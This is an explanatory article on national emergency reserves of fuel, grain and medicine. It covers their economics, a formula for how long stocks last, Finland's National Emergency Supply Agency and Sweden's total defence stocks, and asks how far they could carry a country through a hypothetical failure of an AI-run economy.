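# National emergency reserves of fuel, grain and medicine, and whether they could outlast a failed AI-run economy

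## What an emergency reserve is and what it depends on

An emergency reserve is a store of essential goods, such as fuel, grain or medicine, that a state keeps or makes companies keep in case normal supply breaks down. Officials in imperial China bought grain for public granaries around the harvest and sold it in spring and summer, when private stocks ran low. Today the best-known reserves hold oil, and several countries also store food and medical supplies.

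Reserves are one part of security of supply, a country's ability to keep essential goods and services available during serious disruption. Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency, in *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026), also counts critical infrastructure as part of it. Civil preparedness is the practical side of security of supply and consists of the plans, stocks and exercises that authorities, companies and households use to get ready for a crisis. The European Commission's *EU stockpiling strategy* (2025) says people should be able to manage on their own supplies for at least 72 hours.

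Reserves differ in who owns the goods. The state owns state stocks, though private companies often store them. Companies own compulsory stocks, which the law requires them to hold beyond what their business needs. Switzerland relies on compulsory stocks. The government decides which goods the country needs and how much of each, and private businesses own them, according to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Strategic stockpiling*. Finland has both kinds, as well as security stocks, which companies hold under agreements with the supply agency.

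Most of these goods spoil or go out of date, so their holders rotate them, selling old stock into the normal market before it spoils and replacing it. According to *Methods and tools*, Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency agrees quantities with companies so that the reserve circulates through their ordinary operations, rather than keeping separate stockpiles of its own. This costs little and keeps the goods fresh, but it also makes the reserve depend on the same trade whose failure it is meant to cover.

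### Why markets hold too little for rare crises

A reserve costs money every year but is useful only in a crisis. *Funding of compulsory stocks*, from the Swiss supply office, lists the yearly costs as capital, warehouse rent, insurance, transport, administration and handling. For oil, Stelter and Nishida (2013), in *Focus on Energy Security*, put these costs at $7 to $10 per barrel per year, at least half of which goes to buying the oil. They estimate the average yearly benefit at about $50 per barrel, using a computer model that simulated thousands of possible disruptions over 30 years. The figures are old, and the model covered only worldwide shortages of crude oil, so they don't apply to a breakdown inside one country. But even if the true benefit to society were half as large, it would still be more than twice the cost.

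Holding the oil may not be profitable for its owner. The $50 consists of avoided losses in national income and lower import bills, spread over whole economies, while the owner collects only the sale price. At $8 a year, a barrel held for twenty years before a crisis has cost $160 to keep, before interest on those payments. The owner must recover that in a single sale, when a government is most likely to cap the price.

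Economists call a benefit that goes to others an externality, and Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) argue in *The Law and Economics of Resilience* that this one leads companies across the economy to prepare too little. Elliott and Jackson (2025) give an example in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*. Suppose that productivity in the $500 billion market for integrated circuits falls by 5 percent. In the long run, once buyers and producers have adjusted, the loss is about $25 billion. In the short run, factories cannot find other suppliers, so a 5 percent shortage of circuits stops production of 5 percent of all the final goods that contain them, a loss of about $250 billion. A chipmaker deciding how many spare chips to store has little reason to consider the lost production of cars and washing machines.

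*Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a theoretical model of companies and their inventories. In the model, private incentives push companies towards lean, just-in-time stocks, and near a critical point, small changes in those stocks have disproportionately large effects on the stability of the whole system. The model has not yet been tested against real data.

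John Maynard Keynes complained in 1938 that "there is no sufficient incentive to the individual enterprise to store surplus stocks". He wanted the British state to offer storage because it could borrow more cheaply than merchants and run larger warehouses.

Dresch (1984), in *U.S. Strategic Stockpile Policy*, argued instead that private speculators would store about the right amount of strategic minerals by weighing a rare but very large wartime profit against small yearly losses. On this view, a government stockpile would mostly displace private ones, because speculators would expect lower prices in a war. In theory, companies could also prepare too much, each hoping to take its rivals' customers in a crisis. Bloomfield and Gordon think this effect is usually the weaker one, but concede that there is no good estimate of how far companies fall short.

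But Dresch's argument holds only if speculators do not expect the government to seize their stocks, ration them or cap prices, and Dresch himself doubted that investors would ever believe a promise not to do so. Wright and Williams (1982), in *The Roles of Public and Private Storage in Managing Oil Import Disruptions*, start from the same scepticism about public storage, but show that it can substantially reduce the harm done by a future price ceiling if the government cannot rule one out. Dresch may well be right about ordinary price spikes in minerals. But it is hard to imagine a government leaving prices alone in a shortage of food or heating fuel severe enough to threaten lives, and merchants know this when they decide how much to store.

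### How long a stock lasts

A stock is a fixed amount, while consumption and production are flows, so much per month. To compare the two, planners express the stock as months of cover, its size divided by normal monthly consumption. Call this number S. Rationing cuts use by some share r of the normal amount, and farms, factories and ports still supply some share p. Each month, then, people use 1 − r of a normal month's supply, p of that is new, and the rest has to come out of the store. This gives:

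endurance in months = S / (1 − r − p)

Take a country with nine months of grain. If rationing cuts use by a quarter (r = 0.25) and farms and imports still provide a quarter of normal supply (p = 0.25), the store loses half a month's worth of grain each month and lasts 9 / 0.5 = 18 months. Other values of r and p change the answer a great deal:

| Cut by rationing (r) | Still produced or imported (p) | Months of cover used per month | Endurance when S = 9 |
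|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 9 months |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 12 months |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 18 months |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 36 months |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 90 months |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | no limit |

The country could extend its supply from 18 months to 36 by doubling its grain stock or by raising production from a quarter of normal to half. When r + p reaches 1, the stock need never run out, because new supply covers everything people still use. Long-term survival therefore depends on production and rationing, and the size of the stock determines how long a country has to get them going. The Finnish agency similarly says in *Security of supply in Finland* that its buffers of grain and oil "buy time" for authorities and companies to activate their own plans.

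The formula treats r and p as constant, but they rarely will be. Food can be rationed only so far, since people must eat. Harvests come once or twice a year, and production may fall as spare parts and fertiliser run out. If p in the grain example fell from a quarter to zero after six months, the remaining six months of cover would shrink by 0.75 a month, and the grain would run out after 14 months instead of 18.

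Official figures for cover can rest on an unstated assumption about p. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates the oil reserves of its member countries, requires each net importer to hold at least 90 days of cover. The IEA deducts 10 percent of the stock for oil that nobody can get out, such as the dregs at the bottom of tanks, and divides the rest by daily net imports. This calculation assumes that a country's own oil production continues unchanged, which affects the result most for big producers. The Department of Energy's *SPR Quick Facts* equates the 594.7 million barrels in the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve at the end of 2021 with about 1,206 days of net imports. Americans use roughly 20 million barrels a day, so if domestic production also stopped, the same oil would last about one month.

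Endurance also doesn't measure the release rate, which is the most that operators can take out of a stock and deliver in a day. The IEA's (2025) indicators of oil and gas security list withdrawal capacity separately from the days of demand that a stock could meet. Suppose that the country in the example needs half of its normal consumption from the store but can deliver only three tenths. From the first day, people receive 55 percent of normal supply instead of 75 percent, even though the granaries are full. The grain then lasts 30 months, but only because it is released more slowly.

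Engineers designed the American oil reserve to deliver 4.4 million barrels a day for up to 90 days, according to *Energy Security* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. But its largest sustained release up to 2025, in 2022, ran at about 1 million. The president had ordered that rate, so it was not necessarily the maximum, but even this pace required repeated emergency repairs to leaking pumps and pipes. Commercial pipelines, storage and refineries also limit deliveries. In March 2026, IEA members agreed on a larger joint release, with a planned combined rate of 3 million barrels a day (S&P Global, 2026).

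### Four questions to ask of any reserve

A full reserve can still be out of reach if the people who need it depend on a system that has failed along with the rest of the economy. Four questions help reveal this dependence.

1. Does the reserve depend on the normal system for storage and rotation? Crude oil can lie in a salt cavern for years without a buyer. A refrigerated medicine needs electricity every hour, and goods that rotate through a company's sales go stale when the sales stop. Some supplies hardly keep at all: the European Commission gives the example of medical radioisotopes.

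2. Does it depend on the normal system for the decision and the means of release? Someone has to have the authority to open the store, and the order has to arrive. Finland's justice ministry, Justitieministeriet (2026), has published an act under which some uses of a security stock require a permit from the economy ministry. The means are physical. To get oil out of the American caverns, operators pump in water from rivers or lakes, which pushes the oil up, so they need working pumps and power.

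3. Does it depend on the normal system for distribution? This includes any processing on the way. Nobody can put crude oil in a tractor. As GAO describes the route, it travels through commercial pipelines or by ship to refineries, and the fuel then goes on to distribution centres. Grain likewise needs lorries, mills and ovens before it is bread.

4. Does it depend on the normal system for refilling? Nearly every reserve does, since its managers buy from the same producers as everyone else. Refilling can also be slow even in good times: the American reserve empties about six times faster than it fills.

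A decoupled reserve is one that people can reach, distribute and use when the normal supply system has stopped. Its goods keep without outside power or regular customers, people near the store can decide to open it and have the tools to do so, and the transport and processing have their own fuel and staff. It may well have been filled through ordinary trade. If refilling it also depends on trade, people can still use what is there, but they are independent only until the stock runs out.

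Reserves vary in how decoupled they are from outside systems, and size is a poor guide to this. Three days of tinned food and bottled water in a kitchen cupboard need almost nothing from outside systems, while the American oil reserve, which held just over 413 million barrels in December 2025, depends on them at nearly every step after storage.

### The hypothesis of a failed AI-run economy

In an AI-run economy, AI systems would plan and operate most production, transport and trade, and few people could do the work without them. Such an economy would fail if these systems stopped, or if people no longer dared to rely on them, across a whole country or the whole world. No such economy exists, so everything about its failure is hypothesis. The failure would be a hard test for reserves because governments built them mainly for wars, embargoes and bad harvests, in which much of the economy keeps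 working. Here p might fall for food, fuel and medicine together, and the means of releasing and distributing the reserves might fail at the same time. The cost of the AI services would be a bad measure of the damage. The economist Larry Summers, whom Elliott and Jackson quote, made this point about electricity: it may be only 4 percent of the economy, but without it "there wasn't really going to be much economy".

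How much a reserve can help depends largely on how long the failure lasts. In an outage of days, no national stock is in danger of running out, but it may be hard to get the goods out in time. The American oil reserve has up to 13 days to begin deliveries after an order, so people would live on what they had at home and what shops could still supply. State and compulsory stocks are most useful in a failure lasting months, provided they can be released fast enough and somebody can still run the lorries and the mills.

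After a permanent loss of supply, any reserve will run out unless r + p, the cut in use plus new supply as shares of normal use, reaches 1 first. People would have to restore production by other means while living on the reserve. If they used a quarter less grain than normal and had no new supply, a nine-month reserve would last twelve months, which is long enough for one harvest in most northern countries.

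## Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency

Finland has enough grain in reserve for about nine months and enough fuel for about five. The National Emergency Supply Agency, an office of roughly 100 people in central Helsinki, manages both reserves. *Eighty years of comprehensive resilience and security of supply*, from the employers' federation EK, counts Finland among the few European countries that have invested in resilience continuously since the Second World War. Finland is therefore a good case for studying what even a well-kept reserve depends on.

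### From wartime committees to a government agency

In the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025*, Riku Huttunen, the last chairman of the agency's board, traces its roots to the National Board of Economic Defence of the 1950s and, "in spirit", to the National Wartime Economy Committees of the 1920s. A 1930 law required businesses and municipalities to help organise defence preparations. Companies' current duty to give the agency information goes back to that law, according to the Finnish Government's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lagar om tryggande av försörjningsberedskapen*, the bill for the act now in force.

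According to an earlier Finnish Government report to parliament, the energy crisis of the 1970s drew attention to a different danger, dependence on events abroad. A 1982 act created the security stocks that companies hold by agreement. The government first set general targets for the whole field in 1988, and the agency opened in January 1993 under a 1992 act. In 2008 lawmakers abolished an older planning commission for the defence economy and reorganised the agency's network of companies.

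Under the 1992 act, which was in force until 2026, the agency was a public body whose staff had ordinary employment contracts, although some of them exercised considerable power over companies, for instance in a gas emergency. On 1 April 2026 a new act made it a government agency and its staff civil servants, whom the state can order to work in emergency conditions. The change matters because a reserve needs staff who are obliged to come to work.

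The new act also abolished the agency's board. A director general now runs the agency under the economy ministry, and all ministries have seats in a steering group that monitors its finances and targets, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *New Security of Supply Act enters into force* (2026). Businesses give their views through a separate council, whose chairman, Topi Manner, heads the telecommunications company Elisa.

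### A hundred staff and 1,500 companies

The agency had 105 employees in 2025: 90 specialists, 7 managers and 8 assistants. According to EK, private companies own and run 90 percent of Finland's critical infrastructure, so much of the agency's work is getting companies to plan together.

Authorities and businesses meet in sectors and pools. In a sector, authorities, trade associations and the most important firms monitor preparedness across a whole field, such as logistics. Businesses lead the pools, which cover narrower trades. The logistics sector has four pools, for air transport, land transport, maritime transport and ports. The government counted 24 pools in 2025, while EK puts the number at about thirty. The agency contracts with a trade association, which employs a secretary for the pool at public expense. The pool's companies then study what could interrupt their work, prepare measures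 against it and share what they know. The agency combines their reports into an overview of the country's supply.

About 1,500 companies are considered critical to security of supply. EK stresses that they take part voluntarily and get exercises, joint projects and shared information in return. Heli Tammivuori, a director at the agency, says in Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness* that companies remain highly motivated, but that they must benefit enough to keep giving time and money. The article is undated but predates the 2026 act.

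The system relies on law as well as goodwill. According to the National Emergency Supply Agency, laws in many industries require operators to keep their critical processes running. The agency can also demand information about a company's capacity, premises and staff, and under the old act a company that refused risked a fine. But none of this makes a firm store much more than its business needs, so the state has to pay or compel firms to hold larger stocks.

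### The fund and the levy on energy

Since April 2026 the state budget has covered the running costs of the agency, its sectors and its pools, at about €25 million a year, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding*. The same functions cost €33.9 million in 2024. The newer figure may be lower partly because the first budget covers only the nine months from April. The agency pays for stocks, support for companies' preparations, development projects and crisis measures from the National Emergency Supply Fund, which lies outside the state budget.

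The fund's balance is about €2 billion, but most of this is the value of stored goods, especially oil, and can't be spent. Under the bill for the new act, the agency must hand over any cash above €150 million to the treasury. In a crisis it can borrow up to €600 million with the government's permission. The older limit of €200 million, which still appears in the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finances*, had not changed since 1994, and inflation had reduced its real value. Raimo Luoma, who studied the authorities' crisis powers for the justice ministry in 2019, had suggested a limit of about €2 billion.

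The argument for keeping such a fund outside the budget is that the agency can spend from it quickly. During the pandemic in 2020, the agency used it to keep essential goods moving by ship between Finland, Sweden and the Baltic states. Such measures have cost tens of millions of euros at a few days' notice, and the government judges that a loan or supplementary budget would have come too late.

The fund's regular income is the strategic stockpile fee, which is legally a tax and which people and companies pay with their energy taxes. It suits the problem of under-storage fairly well because nearly everyone who benefits from the reserve pays a share. But the income had been shrinking. Parliament had fixed the rates in cents per litre or kilowatt hour and never raised them with prices, while consumers used energy more efficiently and moved from oil to electricity, which had a low rate, and to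 wood, which had none. Revenue fell from a peak of nearly €48 million a year in the 2010s to €38.4 million in 2024, when it no longer covered the €39.3 million cost of storing the state's goods. Dividends from shares in the electricity grid company Fingrid helped to fill the gap, but under the reform those go to the treasury.

The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laeiksi nestemäisten polttoaineiden valmisteverosta annetun lain liitteen* (2025) therefore proposed a second law to raise the yield from €36 million to €92 million in a full year. The agency expects about €66 million in 2026, when the higher rates apply for only part of the year, and €92 million in 2027. The new rates below come from the Finnish Tax Administration's *Tax rates on electricity and certain fuels* and, for oil, its *Tax rates on liquid fuels*.

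| Energy source | Levy before April 2026 | Levy from 1 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.013 cents per kWh | 0.085 cents per kWh |
| Natural gas | €0.084 per MWh | €0.10 per MWh |
| Coal | €1.18 per tonne | €0.71 per tonne |
| Fuel peat | none | €0.10 per MWh |
| Light fuel oil in combined heat and power plants | 0.35 cents per litre | 0.10 cents per litre |
| Heavy fuel oil in combined heat and power plants | 0.28 cents per kg | 0.12 cents per kg |

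A household that uses 10,000 kWh of electricity a year now pays €8.50 towards the national reserve instead of €1.30, before value added tax. The charge is small, but it is oddly uneven across energy sources. Electricity now carries 85 cents per megawatt hour, while all the heating fuels in the table carry about 10 cents when converted to energy content.

The electricity industry's association, Energiateollisuus (2026), objected that the whole increase falls on clean electricity, which it regards as one of Finland's competitive advantages, and that industry bears nearly half of the increase. For factories in the lower tax class, the levy is now larger than the electricity tax. Transport used to supply almost 60 percent of the revenue and industry about 15 percent. On these figures, industry's share rises to roughly a third.

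The government concedes that the levy doesn't particularly fall on the goods that matter for security of supply and has simply been a way to raise money. The finance committee of the Eduskunta, Finland's parliament, said the reform proceeded without a thorough study of the alternatives. One argument for the choice is that the government expects electricity use to grow and the use of taxed fuels to shrink, though nobody knows by how much. Fingrid's forecasts for electricity use in 2035 range from 104 to 159 terawatt hours, and at the new rate the difference would be worth about €47 million a year if all of it were taxable. Funding for emergency stocks still depends on how much energy Finns use, although much less of it now depends on petrol.

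### Three ways of holding stocks

State stocks, the core of the system, contain crude oil and oil products, grain, seed, protein for animal feed, medicines and hospital equipment, and certain alloys and chemicals that industry has to import. According to the bill, the agency owns these goods, but many of them are stored in warehouses and pass through businesses that belong to others. The agency's remark that it has no "actual stockpiles of its own" is therefore easy to misread.

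The government releases state stocks only if companies cannot cover a shortage by using their own stocks and buying more through their usual channels. This order makes sense because a release at the wrong moment can disrupt a market that still works. Government departments also keep separate stores for their own operations, such as the armed forces' explosives.

Compulsory stocks exist for imported fuels and for medicines. The state compensates drug manufacturers and importers for the cost, but fuel companies get nothing.

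In a security stock agreement, a company promises to hold for three to ten years a certain quantity of a material, such as a chemical, beyond its business needs. It buys the goods with a bank loan. The state guarantees the loan and subsidises the interest. The company owns the stock and may draw on it, with the economy ministry's permission, if its production would otherwise stop or fall substantially. It must then refill the stock by a date the ministry sets. The ministry can also allow temporary use for up to four months when prices jump or a delivery is late.

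The government's list of eligible goods covers 183 customs codes, from raw materials to batteries and machine parts, but companies seem to make little use of the scheme. The interest subsidy cost an average of €146,000 a year in the three years before the bill. If it covered all the interest on loans at 3 percent, those loans would total about €5 million. The true total may be several times higher, because the subsidy may cover only part of the interest, but it is still tiny compared with a fund of €2 billion. The government admits that companies don't always find it attractive to borrow money to hold stocks.

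The bill adds two kinds of contract that may be more useful in a long crisis. In a capacity reserve, the agency pays a company to maintain the ability to supply something, and the company decides which materials it needs to store. In a production reserve, the company starts making an agreed product for the agency once conditions reach an agreed threshold. Both are meant to secure p, the share of normal supply that continues in a crisis, whereas an ordinary stock only adds to S, the months of cover.

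### Nine months of grain, five months of fuel

The published figures for grain differ. The government adopted its current targets for security of supply on 24 October 2024, in decision 568/2024. According to the bill, the decision calls for enough grain to cover six months of average human consumption and enough fuel to meet five months of energy needs in a crisis. But Tuomo Mäenpää, a specialist at the agency, gave figures of nine months for grain and five for fuel in a newspaper article of 30 August, *Så länge räcker beredskapslagren* (Eriksson, 2026). The Nordic Labour Journal had already reported the same numbers. Most likely, six months is the target and the agency now holds more grain than it must. Outsiders cannot check this, because the agency keeps the details of its stocks secret.

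The grain target covers food for people but not animal feed. The reserves would run out much sooner if farmers also used them to keep pigs and chickens alive, and would last as planned only if the state left the animals without that grain.

Planners estimate the fuel that power and heating plants, transport authorities, the armed forces and the internal security services would need in a crisis, and store five months' worth. If a country in crisis used half its normal amount of fuel, this reserve would equal only two and a half months of normal consumption. The five-month figure already accounts for rationing, so subtracting the same rationing as r in the formula S / (1 − r − p) would count it twice.

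The bill also explains that officials base the length of the period on how long the stock must keep an essential function at its minimum level before other measures, such as rationing or a change in production, begin to take effect. The targets of five and six months are therefore estimates of how long those measures would take to begin working.

### Where the reserve depends on normal trade

Of the four questions to ask about any reserve, Finland has the most reassuring answer on storage and rotation. Grain in a dry silo and diesel in a clean tank keep for months, so if trade halted, people would probably use up Finland's two main reserves before much of them spoiled. Medicines are more of a problem. The government writes that some products are hard to rotate, which leads to waste, and that state stocks work badly for anything that warehouses handle as single packages.

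Releasing goods used to be slow. A company reported a need, the agency made a proposal to the economy ministry, the ministry consulted other ministries, and the full government then decided. The government called this process rigid. Under the bill, the economy ministry decides alone in most disruptions, and the health ministry decides on medicines and protective equipment. The full government still decides in emergency conditions, as defined by the Emergency Powers Act, so ministers must still meet in the worst crises, when communications are most likely to be down.

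All the security stocks and some of the state's own stocks are in privately owned warehouses, so the bill allows the agency to call in the police if it cannot get in. The warehouses' locations are secret, which makes sabotage harder, but it also means that a mayor whose town has lost contact with Helsinki may not know that there is grain ten kilometres away. The mayor would also have no authority to use it. A more decoupled system would accept some risk of theft or attack so that people near a store could use it.

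Distribution depends on the companies' lorries, fuel terminals, mills and order systems. The law has required the agency to place its oil where it can reach end users in time, and the agency practises deliveries with the people who would make them. The agency reports that its KETJU26 exercise brought together the armed forces, the logistics sector and the pool for liquid fuels. Salminen, who summed up the event, thought the open discussion had been its greatest benefit. Such discussion is useful, but it gives little indication of how many litres a day the participants could deliver during a blackout. The agency publishes no release rate for its stocks.

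Janne Känkänen, the director general, writes in the annual review that Finnish society increasingly relies on data, networks, artificial intelligence and automated systems, and that this increases "both efficiency and vulnerability". Geography is another source of vulnerability. Mäenpää considers the isolation of Åland, a group of islands between Finland and Sweden, a serious weakness in a crisis, whatever the national stocks contain.

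Finally, the reserves are refilled on the open market. The bill lists working national and international markets, a strong economy and open transport routes among the foundations of the system.

Finland's reserve therefore only partly meets the definition of a decoupled reserve. The agency openly describes its stocks as "integrated into natural logistics chains". A serious argument for this approach is that regular trade keeps the goods fresh and people in practice. A driver who collects diesel from a terminal every week will know how to do so in a crisis. A sealed depot would need its own lorries, pumps and guards, and might go twenty years without making a real delivery.

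Finland's tankers are the best example of the argument for keeping emergency reserves in commercial use. The agency and the pension insurer Ilmarinen jointly own seven companies, each of which has one oil-products tanker or one tugboat. Under a 2013 arrangement, the oil company Neste hires the ships for its own business, and in a crisis the agency has the right to decide where they sail. The crews are at sea all year, and a customer pays most of the cost. Keeping seven idle vessels and their crews equally ready would cost more.

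The argument works in a blockade or a trade war, when the companies can still function, but it is much weaker if their own systems stop. Experienced drivers would then help a great deal, provided they could load without a digital order and knew where to go. There is very little published evidence on whether they could. The agency owns a company, Suomen Huoltovarmuusdata, which runs secure data centres with duplicate hardware for critical information systems, so it has at least prepared for the loss of a computer centre.

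### The first three days

Until these stocks reach shops, people will have to live on what they have at home. The Finnish authorities advise every household to prepare to manage on its own for at least 72 hours. These home supplies are also the reserves in the country that depend least on the AI-run economy.

In a survey for the Finnish National Rescue Association, 54 percent of respondents said that their household met the recommendation, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Overall situational picture of security of supply 16 December 2025* (2025). Yet about a third of those who considered themselves well prepared had made no provision for a long power cut or a break in the water supply. If these were the same 54 percent, only about 36 percent of households were ready for the events in which the advice matters most. People also tend to overstate their preparedness in such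 surveys.

The authorities are now revising the recommendation. The National Emergency Supply Agency's news list, *Together, we can accomplish great things and endure any hardships*, says the new version is planned for February and will focus mainly on people's basic needs. It is not yet known whether it will still say three days. That may be enough time for officials to reroute deliveries after a local failure, but it looks short for a national one, in which ministers, warehouse owners and hauliers would first have to make contact with one another.

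### What Finland learned from Ukraine

In April 2026 the National Emergency Supply Agency announced that it would publish a scenario of military force against Finland, explaining that companies should now prepare for crises that are unlikely but severe and long (National Emergency Supply Agency, 2026). The resulting *Scenario on the use of military force against Finland* (National Emergency Supply Agency, 2026) includes protecting the population, as well as its livelihood, in its definition of security of supply. The agency used Ukraine as evidence of what a long crisis is like. It had followed the war for four and a half years and sent officials and company representatives there on study visits.

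The National Emergency Supply Agency's main asset is a stockpile, but its *Lessons from Ukraine for Finland’s Security of Supply* (2026) concludes that in a prolonged crisis, society cannot rely only on stocks, backup systems or protecting single functions. Jarna Hartikainen, the agency's head of planning, says that society must be able to keep working during a disruption that lasts for years, and that people then need above all to adapt, repair and carry on in changed conditions.

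For a nine-month grain reserve to last four and a half years (54 months), rationing and continuing supply would together have to cover 83 percent of normal use. For a five-month fuel reserve, the figure is 91 percent. A country that can manage this is already living almost entirely on current production and imports, with the reserves covering only about a sixth of normal grain use and a tenth of normal fuel use.

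Three of the agency's six lessons concern keeping production going under attack. Critical functions should be spread over many sites, because losing a small plant does less harm than losing a large one. Repair crews and parts must be ready, so that damage does not accumulate. Every operator also needs to know what it would do without electricity, telecommunications or transport, because all other functions depend on them. In the Nordic Labour Journal, Tammivuori says that 60 percent of Russian attacks are directed at energy infrastructure.

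The other lessons are that authorities and companies must share information quickly, as when a mobile application tells residents to take shelter, that they must work closely together, because businesses provide many of the essential services, and, most importantly, that there must be enough staff. Staffing is difficult for Finland because the armed forces reserve some companies' production capacity, premises and personnel for wartime. An engineer who can repair a transformer may also be assigned to a military unit, so planners cannot rely on the same person for both jobs.

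According to *Raportti* (2026), a Suomenmaa news item of 27 October, the report also advises against concentrating all control in the capital during a crisis. The new rules on releasing stocks conflict with this advice, because they leave every decision to ministers in Helsinki. The government could resolve the conflict fairly easily by letting regional officials open certain stores after a set time without contact. Perhaps secret plans already provide for this. The agency has kept Finland's vulnerabilities and detailed needs out of the public version, so outsiders can learn the general lessons but not which stores, plants or procedures should change.

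Ukraine kept its western borders open, and foreign governments sent it money, fuel, generators and spare parts throughout the war. Finland would hope for similar help through Sweden and Norway. Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence for a war in which other countries still function, but much weaker evidence for a failure that also hits the countries sending help.

### Several disruptions at once

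*Climate risks could multiply disruptions to Finland's security of supply* (Väätäinen, 2026) summarises a study by the Finnish Institute of International Affairs and the agency, which also provided most of the funding. The study looks at overlapping crises in the context of climate change, but its reasoning applies more widely. The researchers examined medicines, critical raw materials, fertilisers and the increasingly electric energy system, and found all four vulnerable because a few countries produce most of the goods and buyers depend on individual suppliers.

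Much medicine production, for example, takes place in China and India. A heatwave or flood there can stop factories and block ports, and the same extreme weather can raise demand for medicines. If a war or trade dispute has already disrupted alternative routes, buyers have no other way to get them. Emma Hakala, who led the project, says Finland has no shared understanding of how climate change, the energy transition and geopolitical crises together affect its supply.

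Planners state cover separately for each good, which can mislead when crises overlap. If fuel runs out after five months and the mills and lorries stop, the last four months of a nine-month grain reserve are of little use to a city. The authorities could avoid this by setting fuel aside for food transport from the first day, which would leave less for other users. A figure for how long the whole chain from silo to bakery could keep running would be more useful, but Finland does not publish one.

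Hakala also warns that planners can no longer assume a return to normal after each disruption, because disruptions may recur and accumulate. Stockpiles are badly suited to repeated disruptions. Suppose a country holds five months of fuel, each disruption uses two months' worth, and the agency buys back 1.2 months' worth before the next one. The stock falls to 3 months, recovers to 4.2, falls to 2.2, and continues to decline in this way. It lasts through four disruptions, but when the fifth begins, only 1.8 months of fuel are left. That is too little to cover it, although each disruption uses less than half of a full stock.

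The researchers want the agency to give climate risks more weight in its forecasts, exercises and scenarios, and to get a better overview of the raw materials that the energy transition will require. For the long term, they recommend using less imported material and recycling more of it. Larger stocks are not among the main recommendations in Väätäinen's summary. They would improve the figures above for a while, but Hakala expects that some resources may become permanently harder to get, and the agency might then be unable to refill those stocks too.

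## Swedish total defence: stocks built, sold off and rebuilt

Sweden gave up the last of its food reserves in 2001 and started buying wheat for new ones about 25 years later. Finland kept its stocks throughout, so comparing the two countries can help show what a state loses when it closes a reserve and how long it takes to rebuild one. The Swedish stocks are part of total defence, which prepares the country for war by combining military defence with civil defence, including the supply of the population.

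### Behind the blockade, 1940–45

In April 1940 Germany invaded Denmark and Norway and closed the Skagerrak, the strait between them through which ships from Gothenburg reach the Atlantic. Sweden was neutral and nobody attacked it, but it lost most of its overseas trade, including most of its oil imports. For the next five years it traded mainly with Germany and countries under German control, exchanging iron ore for German coal. Britain and Germany agreed to let a few ships a month sail to and from Gothenburg under safe conduct, though either could stop the traffic.

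Officials had built up some stocks before the war. They rationed coffee from spring 1940, bread from that autumn, and later most other foods. But the blockade lasted about 60 months. By the formula S / (1 − r − p), a stock equal to a year's normal use lasts that long only if continuing supply and the savings from rationing together equal 80 percent of normal use. The stocks can only have been decisive in the first months, while officials set up rationing and engineers worked on substitutes.

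Wood gas was the best-known substitute. A wood gas generator is a stove, mounted on a vehicle, that burns wood or charcoal with too little air. It gives off carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which a petrol engine can burn. Roughly three kilograms of wood replace a litre of petrol. By 1942 about 70,000 Swedish vehicles, most of those still on the road, ran on wood gas. The engines lost much of their power, drivers had to light and clean the stove, and carbon monoxide poisoned some drivers. But Sweden could supply the wood from its own forests and build the equipment in its own workshops.

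Farmers had lost their imported animal feed, and the harvests of 1940 and 1941 were poor. Pulp mills, which could no longer export to the west, turned some of their output into cellulose feed for cattle. This feed, wood gas and German coal all raised p, the share of normal supply that continued.

Sweden would find much of this harder today. The Swedish Board of Agriculture's report *En robust livsmedelsförsörjning i kris och krig* counts diesel among the farm supplies that are very hard to replace at short notice. Sweden makes no tractors, combine harvesters or mineral fertiliser. Engines with electronic controls are also harder to convert to another fuel than engines from 1940.

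During the wartime blockade, Sweden still had working factories, railways and telephones, and people who knew how to run them. The failure of an AI-run economy could instead leave the country with plenty of goods but few people able to move or replace them. Sweden's wartime record is therefore much better evidence about losing imports than about losing skills.

### The Cold War stocks

After 1945 the state prepared for both blockade and war. Jordbruksverket points out that the country imported food in those years and that its farms depended on foreign fertiliser, pesticides and feed, although many Swedes now believe it fed itself. Planners considered stockpiling expensive and avoided it where they could.

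Politicians decided how long a crisis to plan for, and agricultural officials looked for the cheapest mix of measures that would provide enough food for that long. Two of the measures were a crisis diet and a change in what farmers grew. Planners designed the diet so that farmers could produce it with as little nitrogen as possible, presumably because so much fertiliser came from abroad. Stocks covered what these measures could not:

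- Fertiliser and other supplies for crops were to last one growing season.
- Supplies for livestock farming were to keep milk production going through a crisis or war and for some time afterwards.
- Bread grain, sugar, vegetable fat, dried yeast, beans and peas were mainly for northern Sweden in a war.

A separate agency for economic defence held oil, metals and other industrial goods, with much of the oil in caverns blasted out of rock.

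The food stocks in this system were meant only to supply a region that could not feed itself and to give farmers one season to change their production. This is close to the Finnish idea of gaining time, but the Swedish planners had also worked out how farmers should use that time.

### Why the state gave them up

Sweden joined the European Union in 1995. According to Jordbruksverket, the government argued in a defence bill soon afterwards that closer cooperation with European countries would make imports safer, so stocks could be much smaller. In a budget bill it judged that further savings were possible. Officials had wound up most of the stocks of farm supplies by 1997. In a later bill the government assumed that Sweden would have longer to prepare for a war and would not need to hold out as long during one. By 2001 the food stocks were gone too.

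There was a reasonable case for selling the stocks. No war or blockade hit Sweden in the following 25 years, and storing and rotating the stocks would have cost money every year. European trade also worked as the government had hoped.

But the plan depended on Sweden being able to rebuild its defences faster than danger could grow. According to *Robust livsmedelsberedskap* (2025), a report by Sweden's agricultural academy (KSLA), the 2015 defence decision restarted planning for total defence after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The first new grain stores opened in June 2026, eleven years after that decision, so they would not have been available if Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine had spread to Sweden in 2022.

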